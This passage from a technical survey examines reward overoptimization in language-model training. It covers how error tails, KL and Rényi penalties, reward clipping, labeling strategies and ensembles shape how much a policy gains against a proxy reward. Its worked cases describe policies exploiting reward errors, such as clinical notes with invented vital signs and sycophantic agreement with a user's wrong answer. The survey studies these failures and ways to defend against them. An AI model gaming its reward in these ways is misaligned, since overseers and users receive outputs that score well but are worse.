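But Kwa and colleagues' definition of heavy tails counts exponential tails as light, and the theorem fails for them. Let gold be standard normal and the error exponential with mean 1. Below β = 1 there is no optimal policy, so the theorem's limit doesn't exist. Under a KL budget, gold levels off as it did with the Laplace error in the previous section, here at one standard deviation.

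Another of their theorems, about a policy that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold, would exclude this case because it requires P(e > s + 1)/P(e > s) to go to zero as s grows. Gaussian errors meet this condition, but exponential errors do not, because the ratio stays at 1/e. When the condition holds, gold again rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and its tail is both heavy and sufficiently heavier than gold's, gold instead returns to its base average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the tail of the discrepancy determines whether pushing a measure too far is merely useless or harmful.

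Gold reward can also fall back to its average under best-of-n sampling when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws and independent errors. Gold reward kept rising when the errors were normal, but with lognormal or Student-t errors it peaked at roughly 100 to 1,000 draws in five of six combinations and then declined.

### A rare error of limited size

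A real model has finitely many outputs, so its scores have a maximum and ψ is always finite. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a score effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. Part of the problem remains, as an invented example shows. The gold score is standard normal, and the proxy score equals the gold score plus an independent error, which is 100 with probability 0.0001 and otherwise 0.

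The tilt multiplies the odds of an error by exp(100·t) and shifts gold by t.

| t | Share of outputs with the error | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Divergence D | Gold gain from optimizing gold at the same D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5% | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| 0.08 | 23% | 23 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 69 | 0.10 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.15 | 99.7% | 100 | 0.15 | 9.2 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 100% | 101 | 1.00 | 9.7 | 4.4 |

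At 5.7 nats, the policy has gained 69 points of proxy reward but only a tenth of a point of gold reward. Almost all the divergence comes from selecting errors. Gold reward never falls, because the error is independent of it, but it stays nearly flat up to 9.2 nats, or log 10,000. By then virtually every output contains the error, and further tilting raises gold reward at the normal rate.

The error has a variance of 1, the same as gold, and its correlation with the proxy is 0.71. A Gaussian error with that variance would allow a gold gain of 2.4 at 5.7 nats. The difference between the Gaussian and heavy-tailed cases can't be detected from the variance or the correlation.

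The error is harmful when developers use divergence to decide when to stop. A developer who aims for 6 nats, as Ziegler and colleagues did in one of their style tasks, will stop near t = 0.1 and gain almost nothing.

As with the rare exploit in the previous section, best-of-n does better at first, and expected gold is again about 2.9 at 1,000 draws. By 30,000 draws, expected gold drops to 0.9 because the selected output is usually the highest-scoring of a few erroneous outputs.

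### What reward models' tails look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models in 2024. The scores from a model based on Pythia 1.4B looked normally distributed on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The results for Starling 7B-alpha on 30,000 random sequences were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than a normal distribution's. On 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat, which is closer to a realistic base policy, Starling's scores were roughly normal with a longer lower tail.

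They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only a few points above average and was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13 nats and the expected reward by less than 0.03. They concluded that the scores were consistent with light tails, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

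Later tests mostly agree, at least for ordinary outputs:

| Source | Scores examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) | 1,024 answers to each of nine mathematics prompts shown; three reward models in all | Two overlapping normal distributions per prompt |
| Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* | 5,000 completions of each of two partial answers to a competition problem | Irregular body, Gaussian upper tail |
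| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) | 8,192 answers to each of four prompts | Not Gaussian; the longer tail is the lower one |

These samples are small for detecting rare errors. A sample of 16,000 outputs would include the error in the capped example about 80% of the time, but it would include an error that occurs once in a million outputs less than 2% of the time.

Optimization may also reach outputs that ordinary sampling doesn't. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. They then trained a model to attack one of these reward models with raw token sequences that need not make sense as text. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed an upper tail heavier than normal. But this is the tail under the trained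 policy, and ψ depends on the tail under the base policy, so the experiment shows only that very high scores exist and that training can find them.

### Why light tails are not enough

Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, although the optimistic theorem seems to imply that it should keep rising if reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to a failure of the theorem's independence assumption, because outputs with large errors may also have features that make them bad. They also allow that a better search might uncover heavy tails, or that the reward models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavier-tailed errors than open ones.

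An error can average zero at every level of gold and still depend on gold enough to break the result. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, gold is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when gold lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. High proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors. As the score threshold rises, expected gold levels off at 1, not at 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because mediocre outputs with higher gold need a smaller error to reach the threshold.

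Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze best-of-n for right and wrong answers with Gaussian scores. As the previous section showed, wrong answers eventually win if their scores vary more, even when their mean is lower. If correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong ones μ_w and σ_w, the top wrong score catches up with the top correct one at roughly

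n = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2·(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

In the previous section's example, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1 and means one point apart, this is e², or about 7 draws. The two normal clusters reported in *Sample, Don't Search* could produce this pattern, since the cluster with the larger variance dominates the upper tail. The light tails of that cluster don't show whether its answers are better.

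Dependence between the error and gold can matter more than how heavy the error's tail is. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when gold is low. In this example, expected gold falls to its minimum as the threshold rises, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

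They also report that when gold and error are jointly Gaussian, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of the outcome. This relies on their assumption that gold varies more than the error. Under the tilt, expected gold changes by t × (the variance of gold + its covariance with the error). If the error varies more than gold and the covariance is negative enough, the sum is negative and expected gold falls from the start.

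### Bounding the reward

The formula suggests an obvious remedy. If rewards lie in an interval of width w, the tilt can't change the odds between any two outputs by more than a factor of exp(w/β), and ψ is finite for every t. But the height of the ceiling matters. In the capped example, replacing every score above the ceiling with the ceiling itself gives these results:

| Ceiling | Gold gain at 5.7 nats |
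|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 (the curve ends at 1.8 nats) |

A ceiling of 3 recovers most of the 3.4 available from optimizing gold directly. About 1 in 740 outputs reaches 3 through quality alone, against 1 in 10,000 through the error, so good outputs dominate at the top. Only about 1 in 3.5 million reaches 5 through quality alone, so with a ceiling of 5 erroneous outputs dominate instead. Gold then peaks at 1.6 at a divergence of 2.6 nats and falls, although it never fell without a ceiling. It falls because clipping makes the error depend on gold: every erroneous output scores 5 whatever its quality, so the worst outputs get the largest boost. A ceiling of 1 is safe from the error, but the clipped reward no longer distinguishes good outputs from excellent ones.

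The bound has to apply to each output's score. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a bounded function to the average reward doesn't help, because with heavy tails a policy can push the average to any level while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays negligible.

Bounding also distorts the goal when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system would ignore the size of very large gains and losses if its profits were clipped. Converting scores to ranks also bounds them but, as described earlier, makes the best outputs nearly indistinguishable.

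*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several reward transformations for training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with the reinforcement-learning algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO). The paper's own method applies a sigmoid, which ranges from 0 to 1, to the difference between an output's score and that of a reference answer. After one pass through the data, a model judge preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 70.8% of the time on a benchmark of general instructions, after correcting for length. Rescaling rewards by their running minimum and maximum gave 67.0%, and using the original rewards gave 0.1%.

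The policy scored 0.0% when rewards were clipped to within one standard deviation of their mean. The mean and standard deviation appear to be running values, in which case the ceiling would rise with the policy's rewards. Lower fixed ceilings helped, as did raising β from 0.01 to 0.1.

This supports bounding the reward in practice, but doesn't test the tail theory. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to easier training of PPO's critic, the network that predicts future reward, which has trouble learning from very large values. The benefit was smaller with an algorithm that has no critic.

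### Replacing the KL penalty

Another option is to keep the reward and penalize rare, extreme changes in probability more heavily. Zhang and colleagues use the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

D_α(π‖π0) = log( E_π0[ (π/π0)^α ] ) / (α − 1),

which approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1. In the Pareto example, moving the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cut the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats. The Rényi divergence of order 2 rises instead, from 11.5 to 18.4. For α = 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain in expected reward to σ·√(exp(D_2) − 1), so a finite variance is enough to rule out unlimited reward within a budget.

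Zhang and colleagues show that the optimal policy now multiplies each base probability by (r − s0)^(1/(α − 1)) instead of an exponential in r, drops every output that scores below the threshold s0, and renormalizes. For α = 2 the weight is r − s0, so an output scoring 100 gets 100 times the weight of one scoring 1 when s0 = 0. In the capped example, this policy gains 1.22 points of gold at a KL divergence of 1.06 nats. The exponential tilt gains less than 0.08 at that divergence, and optimizing gold directly would gain 1.46.

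Without errors, the same weighting does worse than the tilt, gaining 1.25 points at 0.98 nats compared with 1.40. Kruse and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in risk analysis. For tails between exponential and power-law, such as lognormal tails, they find KL divergence too permissive and the polynomial divergences, which are equivalent to Rényi divergences, too restrictive. They therefore design a family of divergences between the two.

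Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea in training. They made a proxy heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of its scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs, which preserves the ranking of outputs. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but generally rose and leveled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. But they used β = 1 throughout, and at these orders the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty.

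## Bounds on gold reward that assume no exact distribution

The gold curves so far require either the joint distribution of the two rewards or strong assumptions about the error. Developers usually know less, perhaps only the range of the gold reward or the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy. This is still enough to bound how much gold reward a policy can gain or lose.

### A ceiling from the tail of the scores

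The inequality that keeps every policy on or below the reward–KL frontier holds for any function of the output, whether or not anyone optimized it. Applied to gold reward, with D now the KL divergence of an arbitrary policy π from the base policy and μ_g the base policy's mean gold reward, it reads

E_π[g] − μ_g ≤ D/t + (ψ_g(t) − μ_g·t)/t for every t > 0.

This is a case of the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula, which expresses KL divergence as the largest value of E_π[h] − log E_π0[exp(h)] over all functions h. Here h is t·g.

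Gold reward is sub-Gaussian with scale τ if ψ_g(t) − μ_g·t is at most τ²t²/2 for every t, positive or negative. The right side is then at most D/t + τ²t/2. This is smallest at t = √(2D)/τ, which gives

E_π[g] − μ_g ≤ τ·√(2D).

Mroueh derives this bound. The same argument applied to −g shows that gold reward can't fall by more than τ·√(2D) either.

If gold reward has a known range, Hoeffding's lemma limits τ to at most half the width of that range. For a gold reward between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, no policy can change the average by more than √(D/2), however bad its proxy. This limit is 0.1 at D = 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats it is 1, which is uninformative because the average cannot change by more than 1.

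The scale τ is never smaller than the standard deviation σ, and it can be much larger. For an answer that is right 1% of the time, σ is 0.10 but the smallest valid τ is 0.33. In the example with outputs A, B and C, taking the listed rewards as gold, σ is 0.73 and the smallest valid τ is 1.08:

| Divergence D | Largest possible gain | σ·√(2D) | τ·√(2D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.116 | 0.412 | 0.354 | 0.519 |
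| 0.680 | 1.149 | 0.857 | 1.257 |
| 2.367 | 2.345 | 1.599 | 2.345 |
| 2.980 | 2.596 | 1.794 | 2.631 |

The tilt exceeds the third column in every row, so that column is not a bound. The fourth column is a bound and touches the frontier near 2.4 nats. For Gaussian scores, τ equals σ and the bound is exact at every divergence.

For exponential-like tails, Mroueh gives a second version. Scores are sub-gamma if, for some c > 0, ψ_g(t) − μ_g·t is at most τ²t²/(2(1 − c·t)) whenever 0 < t < 1/c. Putting t = √(2D)/(τ + c·√(2D)) into the first inequality gives

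E_π[g] − μ_g ≤ τ·√(2D) + c·D.

Exponential scores with mean 1 satisfy the condition with τ = c = 1. At 2 nats, the bound is 4, and the tilt achieves 3.5.

Developers can't determine τ or c by sampling. They can estimate σ from a sample, but σ is only a lower limit on τ, and both τ and c depend on outputs too rare to appear in the sample. A fixed grading scale solves this for some gold rewards, but Mroueh notes that reward models usually end in a linear layer, so their scores have no built-in range. Another version of the bound uses the trained policy's tail and the reverse divergence KL(π0‖π). Developers can sample from the trained policy, but its rare outputs pose the same problem.

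### Carrying the bound from proxy to gold

A developer may know the proxy's tail but not the gold reward's. Mroueh therefore bounds the gold gain of the tilted policy by its proxy gain minus a term for the proxy's error. The proof takes two lines. Write ψ̄(t) for ψ(t) minus the mean times t. For the policy tilted by the proxy,

proxy gain = β·D + β·ψ̄_r(t),

gold gain ≤ β·D + β·ψ̄_g(t).

Subtracting the first from the second gives

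gold gain ≤ proxy gain − β·[ ψ̄_r(t) − ψ̄_g(t) ].

The bracket equals log E_πg[exp(t·e)]. Here π_g is the base policy tilted by gold at the same β, and e is the proxy's error (r − g) minus the error's mean under the base policy. Mroueh assumes that β times the bracket is at least δ·KL(π_g‖π0) for some δ > 0, which means the proxy overestimates gold more as the policy moves further from the base policy. If the proxy is also sub-Gaussian with scale τ, the gold gain is at most τ·√(2D) − δ·KL(π_g‖π0).

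This bound can't explain the falling gold curves that Gao and colleagues measured, although Mroueh presents it as an explanation. The second line of the proof applies the general inequality for gold at the tilt's own t instead of the best t, so the bound is never tighter than the gold reward's own frontier. That frontier doesn't fall as divergence grows, so if the bound falls, it is only getting closer to the frontier.

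Suppose gold reward and an independent error are both standard normal. The tilt then raises gold reward by exactly t. The sub-Gaussian bound applied directly to gold gives 1.41·t, and the carried-over bound gives 1.5·t.

A simpler result for best-of-n also gives a lower bound on the gold gain. If the proxy is within ε of gold on every output, the gold gain differs from the proxy gain by at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the best-of-n and reference policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. This distance is at most n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)), or 0.25 for n = 2 and 0.70 for n = 10. But ε must bound the error on every output, so the guarantee fails if even one undiscovered exploit has a larger error.

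### A ceiling from the number of comparisons

The sub-Gaussian bound keeps rising with D, as if the developer could always tell which outputs are better. In practice, developers learn this from a limited number of human comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a September 2026 paper by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, derives a bound that includes the number of comparisons.

The model has a large pool of possible responses, each with an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes every response in the pool relevant with probability p, independently. An annotator compares M pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of their rewards or of which will be relevant. The policy then sees the comparisons and the prompt, and picks a relevant response. The base policy picks one without any information about rewards. If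 the average divergence from the base policy is D, every policy satisfies

gold gain ≤ σ·√( 2·min{ D, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The limit in D is again the sub-Gaussian bound. The base policy's choice does not depend on reward, so the gold reward of that choice is normal with scale σ.

For the limit in M, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the other responses, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can't do better than the expected value of Z, the largest of zero and the gains of the relevant compared responses. For any t > 0, exp(t·Z) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t × gain) over these responses, so its average is at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(σ²t²/2). By Jensen's inequality,

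t·E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + σ²t²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing the t that gives the tightest bound yields the result. The argument in effect allows the policy to depend on the exact reward of every compared response, so the bound applies to any method of learning from the comparisons. It also holds when annotators make random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

To show that the limit is nearly attainable, the paper ranks a set of about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair. A policy then draws about e^D relevant responses from the set and keeps the best. When both D and p·√(2M) are large, this gains about σ·√(2·min{D, log(p·√(2M))}). The paper describes the two bounds as within a factor of √2, which is right if p stays fixed while M grows, but the gap is wider when p is small. With p = 0.001 and 100 million comparisons, the useful divergence is 12.2 nats in the upper bound and 2.6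 in the construction, so the gains differ by a factor of more than 2.

The paper recommends a KL budget of about log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons, the upper bound stops rising at 13.3 nats if p = 1 and at 6.4 nats if p = 0.001. Ten times as much data adds about 2.3 nats to the budget. This slow growth is the most useful part of the advice because it doesn't depend on p.

The theorem shows only that extra divergence stops helping, although the paper adds that a larger budget risks overoptimization. In the model, the ideal proxy is each response's expected gold reward given the comparisons. A policy that optimizes this proxy has the same expected gold and proxy rewards, so its expected gold reward doesn't fall as the budget grows. Any fall must come from errors in fitting the proxy.

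A developer knows M and can estimate σ from gold labels, but p is harder to interpret. In the model, comparisons give no information about responses that annotators never saw, but real reward models are useful because they generalize to new text. Taken literally, p would be almost zero for a new prompt whose answers all differ from the training data, and the theorem would then allow almost no gain. The paper treats p as a stylized measure of how well preference data carry over between prompts and gives no way to measure it. Its experiments, covered in the next section, test how gold reward grows with M.

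### The exact cost of optimizing the wrong reward

These ceilings limit the gain but don't show how much a developer loses by using the proxy. Score each policy by its gold reward minus the usual penalty:

J_g(π) = E_π[g] − β·KL(π‖π0).

The best policy by this measure is π_g. By the identity from the first section, any other policy falls short by β times its divergence from π_g. For π_r, the policy tilted by the proxy, the shortfall or regret is

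J_g(π_g) − J_g(π_r) = β·KL(π_r‖π_g).

Dandapanthula and colleagues rewrite this in terms of the error e = r − g. They move from the proxy to gold along the path r_u = r − u·e, with u going from 0 to 1, and let π_u be the tilt by r_u. Define A(u) = log E_π0[exp(t·r_u)]. Its first derivative is −t times the average error under π_u, and its second derivative is t² times the variance of the error. Writing out the log-ratio of π_r to π_g gives KL(π_r‖π_g) = A(1) − A(0) − A′(0). By Taylor's theorem, this is the integral of (1 − u)·A″(u), so

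regret = t·∫₀¹ (1 − u)·Var_πu(e) du.

A constant error causes no regret because it doesn't change the tilt. If the variance v is the same along the whole path, as it is for independent Gaussian error, the regret is t·v/2. Independent Gaussian error doesn't reduce gold reward at a given β, so its regret comes entirely from the extra divergence caused by selecting favorable errors.

The variance of the error along the path can be far larger than under the base policy. In the first section's example, the judge overrates the bad 1% of outputs by 2 points, and half of the tilted policy's outputs are bad at β = 0.22. The regret is 0.85, of which 0.50 is lost gold reward and 0.35 is additional KL penalty. The variance of the error is 0.04 under the base policy and 1 under the tilted one. Using the base policy's variance for the whole path would predict a regret of only 0.09.

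### The coverage bound

Computing the integral requires gold labels for outputs from every policy on the path. A developer can instead label outputs from a single distribution ρ. Let C be the coverage factor, the largest value of π_u(y)/ρ(y) over all outputs and all points on the path. The variance of the error under π_u is at most C times its variance under ρ, and (1 − u) integrates to ½, so

regret ≤ (t/2)·C·Var_ρ(e).

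Dandapanthula and colleagues use this bound to decide which outputs experts should label. Experts label a small sample from ρ, the developer uses the labels to revise the judge, and training optimizes the revised judge. The bound applies with the revised judge as r.

If ρ is the base policy, the bound becomes exact as the tilt weakens, because every policy on the path is then close to ρ. It is loose at strong tilts. In the example with 1% bad outputs, C is 50 and the bound is 4.5, about five times the true regret. A labeled sample can estimate Var_ρ(e), though it may miss rare errors. However, C depends on gold rewards that nobody has measured.

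To choose ρ anyway, Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that gold reward and the revised judge both stay close to the current judge. Each differs from it by a function whose range is at most w and whose standard deviation is at most a under π_j, the policy tilted by the current judge. Each output has a highest probability that any reward within these limits could give it. These maximum probabilities add up to more than 1, and dividing them by their sum gives a distribution called the envelope.

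The envelope has the smallest worst-case coverage factor of any ρ, where the factor is the largest ratio of an output's maximum probability to ρ(y). The largest ratio is at least the ρ-weighted average of the ratios, which equals the sum of the maximum probabilities. The envelope makes all the ratios equal, so it attains this lower bound. But the regret bound also contains Var_ρ(e), which changes with ρ, so the envelope doesn't necessarily minimize the whole bound or the regret itself.

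The maximum for an output comes from a reward that raises this output alone. If π_j gives it probability q, the maximum probability is

q / ( q + (1 − q)·exp(−t·b) ), where b is the smaller of a/√(q(1 − q)) and w.

Rare outputs get the largest boost, up to a factor of exp(t·w). A developer can sample from the envelope by drawing outputs from π_j and randomly rejecting some, mostly common ones. Alternatively, the developer can add to the judge's score a bonus of β times the logarithm of the boost. The envelope is then the tilted optimum, so ordinary training can approximate it.

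Besides the probabilities under π_j, the formula needs only values for a and w. Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that developers typically can't verify the assumption behind those values. The boost also has little effect when every output is very improbable, as is the case for long texts. If q is far below exp(−t·w) for all outputs, they all get nearly the same boost, which cancels in the normalization and leaves the envelope almost identical to π_j.

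### Rare overrated outputs

The envelope's advantage is clearest in a version of the first section's example with one good output and K bad ones. The K bad outputs each have base probability ε/K, and the tilt is strong enough for the judge's errors to matter. Each label corrects the judge only on the labeled output, so the developer has to find all K bad outputs.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that no sampling method can reliably find all K bad outputs with fewer than about K·log K labels. Sampling from the envelope takes on the order of K·log K labels, while sampling from the base policy takes about 1/ε times as many. With 100 bad outputs and ε = 0.01, their theorem guarantees that about 1,500 labels from the envelope find all the bad outputs with 95% probability. Sampling from the base policy would take about 52,000 labels on average.

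The model is pessimistic about learning, because one example of an error often reveals a whole class of them. The clinical-note experiment of Dandapanthula and colleagues depends on this and uses only eight labels. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a Qwen3 model twice that size judged whether they were complete. The judge's rubric rewarded recorded vital signs, so it overrated notes that invented them. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the gold scores in place of physicians. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the rubric after seeing eight notes with both scores, drawn from either the base policy or the envelope. After 128 updates of direct preference optimization, averaged over three runs, the results were:

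| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Gold quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge revised with base samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge revised with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The difference in quality between the two trained policies is 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. The better policy improved on the untrained model by only 0.007, so most of the difference comes from the other policy getting worse. The judge's completeness score rose for both policies and so did not reveal this decline.

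The second experiment follows the theory more closely because it computes the tilt exactly. A Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion parameters answered 58 trivia questions after the user had endorsed a wrong answer. It could give only the correct answer or the user's, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The untrained model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and tilting by the judge at β = 0.25 raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels drawn from the base policy, but it was 2.1% with 256 labels from the envelope.

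Finding all 116 question–answer pairs took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the base policy. A developer who could list the answers would need only 116 labels, so this comparison matters mainly for tasks where nobody can list the possible outputs.

### Gold reward lost to proxy error

Regret includes the KL penalty. For the gold reward alone, the loss at the same β follows from the formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues mentioned earlier:

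E_πg[g] − E_πr[g] = Cov_π0( g, (exp(t·g)/Z_g)·(1 − exp(t·e)/E_πg[exp(t·e)]) ),

where Z_g is the average of exp(t·g) under the base policy. The formula is easier to read after a change of viewpoint. Tilting the base policy by r = g + e is the same as tilting π_g by e, so the loss is also

−Cov_πg( g, exp(t·e) ) / E_πg[exp(t·e)].

The developer loses gold reward when, among the outputs of the gold-optimized policy, a higher exp(t·e) tends to go with lower gold.

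The loss does not always grow with the size of the error or as β falls. It did not in the earlier case of independent, light-tailed errors, for which this covariance is zero. A large error can even increase gold reward. If the proxy is 2g, the error equals the gold reward g, but optimizing the proxy is the same as optimizing gold reward with half the KL penalty.

The loss can also shrink as β falls. Suppose A, B and C have gold rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and the proxy scores B as 2 but is otherwise correct:

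| β | Gold reward from optimizing gold | Gold reward from optimizing the proxy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.549 | 1.368 | 0.180 |
| 0.5 | 2.745 | 2.148 | 0.597 |
| 0.25 | 2.996 | 2.832 | 0.164 |
| 0.1 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0.0005 |

The proxy still ranks C first, so both policies end up choosing C. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' reading does fit proxies that rank a bad output first, such as the judge that prefers bad outputs, where the loss approaches its maximum as β falls.

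They also prove a bound that needs less information. If both rewards lie between −B and B, the loss is at most

(W/β) × (standard deviation of g) × (root-mean-square error),

where both statistics are taken under the base policy and W is at most exp(2B/β). For a weak tilt, W is close to 1, and the bound is nearly attained when the error is exactly opposed to gold, with a mean of zero. A modest labeled sample can estimate both statistics, unless a rare exploit dominates the error. At small β, however, the guaranteed bound is worthless. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, exp(2B/β) is about 500 million, although the loss can't exceed 2.

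### Averaging several reward models

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this bound to derive a guarantee for ensembles. Suppose a developer trains n reward models whose errors are independent across models and average to zero on every output. The root-mean-square error of their mean score then falls as 1/√n. For a fixed β, the expected gap in gold reward between optimizing the ensemble and optimizing the gold reward itself falls at least as fast.

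The exact regret formula suggests that J_g improves even faster. Once the ensemble's errors are small compared with β, the regret is about t/2 times their variance, which falls as 1/n.

Averaging reward models works best against errors that only one model makes. Suppose each of five models overrates a different exploit by 5 points, and β = 0.5. Optimizing a single model multiplies the odds of its exploit, relative to an output with the same true score, by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The average of the five models overrates each exploit by 1 point, which reduces the factor to e², or about 7.4. If all five models overrate the same exploit by 5 points, so does their average, and the factor is still e¹⁰.

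Shared errors are likely when models learn from the same data. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, even an infinite ensemble keeps 71% of the original root-mean-square error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem leaves out systematic bias. In their example, annotators compare helpful answers only with helpful answers and refusals only with refusals, so the data don't determine how the two groups compare. A reward model can then fit every comparison and still rate one group 2 points too high, which at β = 0.5 changes the odds between the groups by a factor of 55.

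Developers can measure disagreement among the models in an ensemble without gold labels. This disagreement shows how much of the error averaging removes, but detecting error that the models share requires gold labels on outputs where they agree.

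## Experiments that reweight samples from the base model

The gold curves so far come from assumed distributions or general inequalities. Several research groups have instead used real scores from large samples of the base policy's outputs.

### From scored samples to curves

For each prompt, draw a pool of S outputs from the base policy, and record the proxy score r_i and gold score g_i of each output i. Then choose a grid of tilt strengths t = 1/β. For each t:

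1. Give output i the weight w_i = exp(t·r_i) / Σ_j exp(t·r_j).
2. Estimate expected proxy reward as R̂ = Σ_i w_i·r_i and expected gold reward as Ĝ = Σ_i w_i·g_i.
3. Estimate the KL divergence as D̂ = Σ_i w_i·log(S·w_i).
4. Average all three over the prompts.

Subtracting the unweighted averages of the scores turns the rewards into gains over the base model. Sampling and scoring take the most compute but happen only once, and each additional β requires only a few more sums.

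These are the formulas for the exact tilt, applied to a base policy that gives each of the S samples in the pool a probability of 1/S. The only error comes from the difference between the pool and the real base policy. In the three-output example, a pool of 14 As, five Bs and one C reproduces the exact curve, but 36% of pools of 20 samples contain no C. With 15 As and five Bs, the estimated proxy reward at t = 2 is 0.71, while the true value is 2.745.

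Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead use sample versions of their covariance identity and of D = t·R − ψ, which give the same numbers. They prove that both estimates converge to the true values as the pool grows, if the averages involved are finite.

The same pool gives best-of-n. Sort the outputs by proxy score, lowest first, and consider every way of choosing n of them. The output in position i wins in a share

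C(i−1, n−1) / C(S, n)

of these choices, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Using the shares as weights on the gold scores gives expected gold reward for every n up to S. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) does this with pools of 256 outputs.

Statisticians call the tilted version self-normalized importance sampling. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) points out that picking a single output from the pool with probability w_i is soft best-of-n. This connection gives the direction of the error in the proxy curve. Soft best-of-n with S draws is a real policy, and its expected proxy reward is the average of R̂ over all possible pools. Its KL divergence from the base policy is at most the average of D̂, because a uniform pick from the pool would reproduce the base policy, and the weights have KL divergence D̂ from uniform. No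 policy lies above the reward–KL frontier, so on average a finite pool puts the proxy curve on or below it. The gold curve has no such guarantee, and a pool that happens to lack exploits makes it look too good.

### How far a pool can reach

Weights on S outputs can be at most log S nats from uniform, and they reach that limit when one output has all the weight. The limit is 9.0 nats for 8,192 outputs, 9.2 for 10,000 and 11.0 for 60,000. Sanz-Alonso (2016) derives a minimum sample size from this limit in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*. As β shrinks, the estimated proxy reward approaches the highest score in the pool, even if the base policy can produce outputs that score much higher.

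The estimated divergence is also too high at this end. A tilt that always picks the top output of its pool of S outputs is best-of-S, whose true divergence is at most log S − (S − 1)/S. For S = 8,192, the bound is 8.0 nats, while D̂ is 9.0.

Estimates become unreliable well before D reaches log S. The divergence D is the average log-ratio of tilted to base probability under the tilted policy, so outputs sampled from the tilted policy are typically about e^D times as likely under it as under the base policy. Under the base policy the ratio averages 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds e^c with probability at most e^(−c). A pool of only e^(D−a) base samples therefore has at most an e^(−a/2) chance of containing any output with a log-ratio above D − a/2.

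Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove this lower limit and a matching upper one, so about e^D samples are necessary and sufficient as long as the log-ratio stays close to its average under the tilted policy. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates the theorem for rare events and notes that the error bound shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of the sample size.

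The condition on the log-ratio matters a great deal at the divergences developers use. For a tilt, the standard deviation of the log-ratio is t·√ψ″(t), which equals √(2D) for Gaussian scores. This equals D at 2 nats and is more than half of D at 6 nats. The table shows how much one standard deviation adds to the required sample. For a pool of 8,192, the last column gives the share of the tilted policy's outputs that score above the level a base output reaches once in 8,192 draws.

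| Divergence D | e^D | e^(D + √(2D)) | Tilted outputs above that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 55 | 5% |
| 4 | 55 | 920 | 20% |
| 6 | 400 | 13,000 | 42% |
| 9 | 8,100 | 560,000 | 72% |

At D = 6 nats, a pool of 8,192 outputs would barely cover the region where 42% of the tilted policy's outputs lie, even though it would be more than large enough by the e^D rule alone. Enlarging the pool tenfold adds only 2.3 nats to log S.

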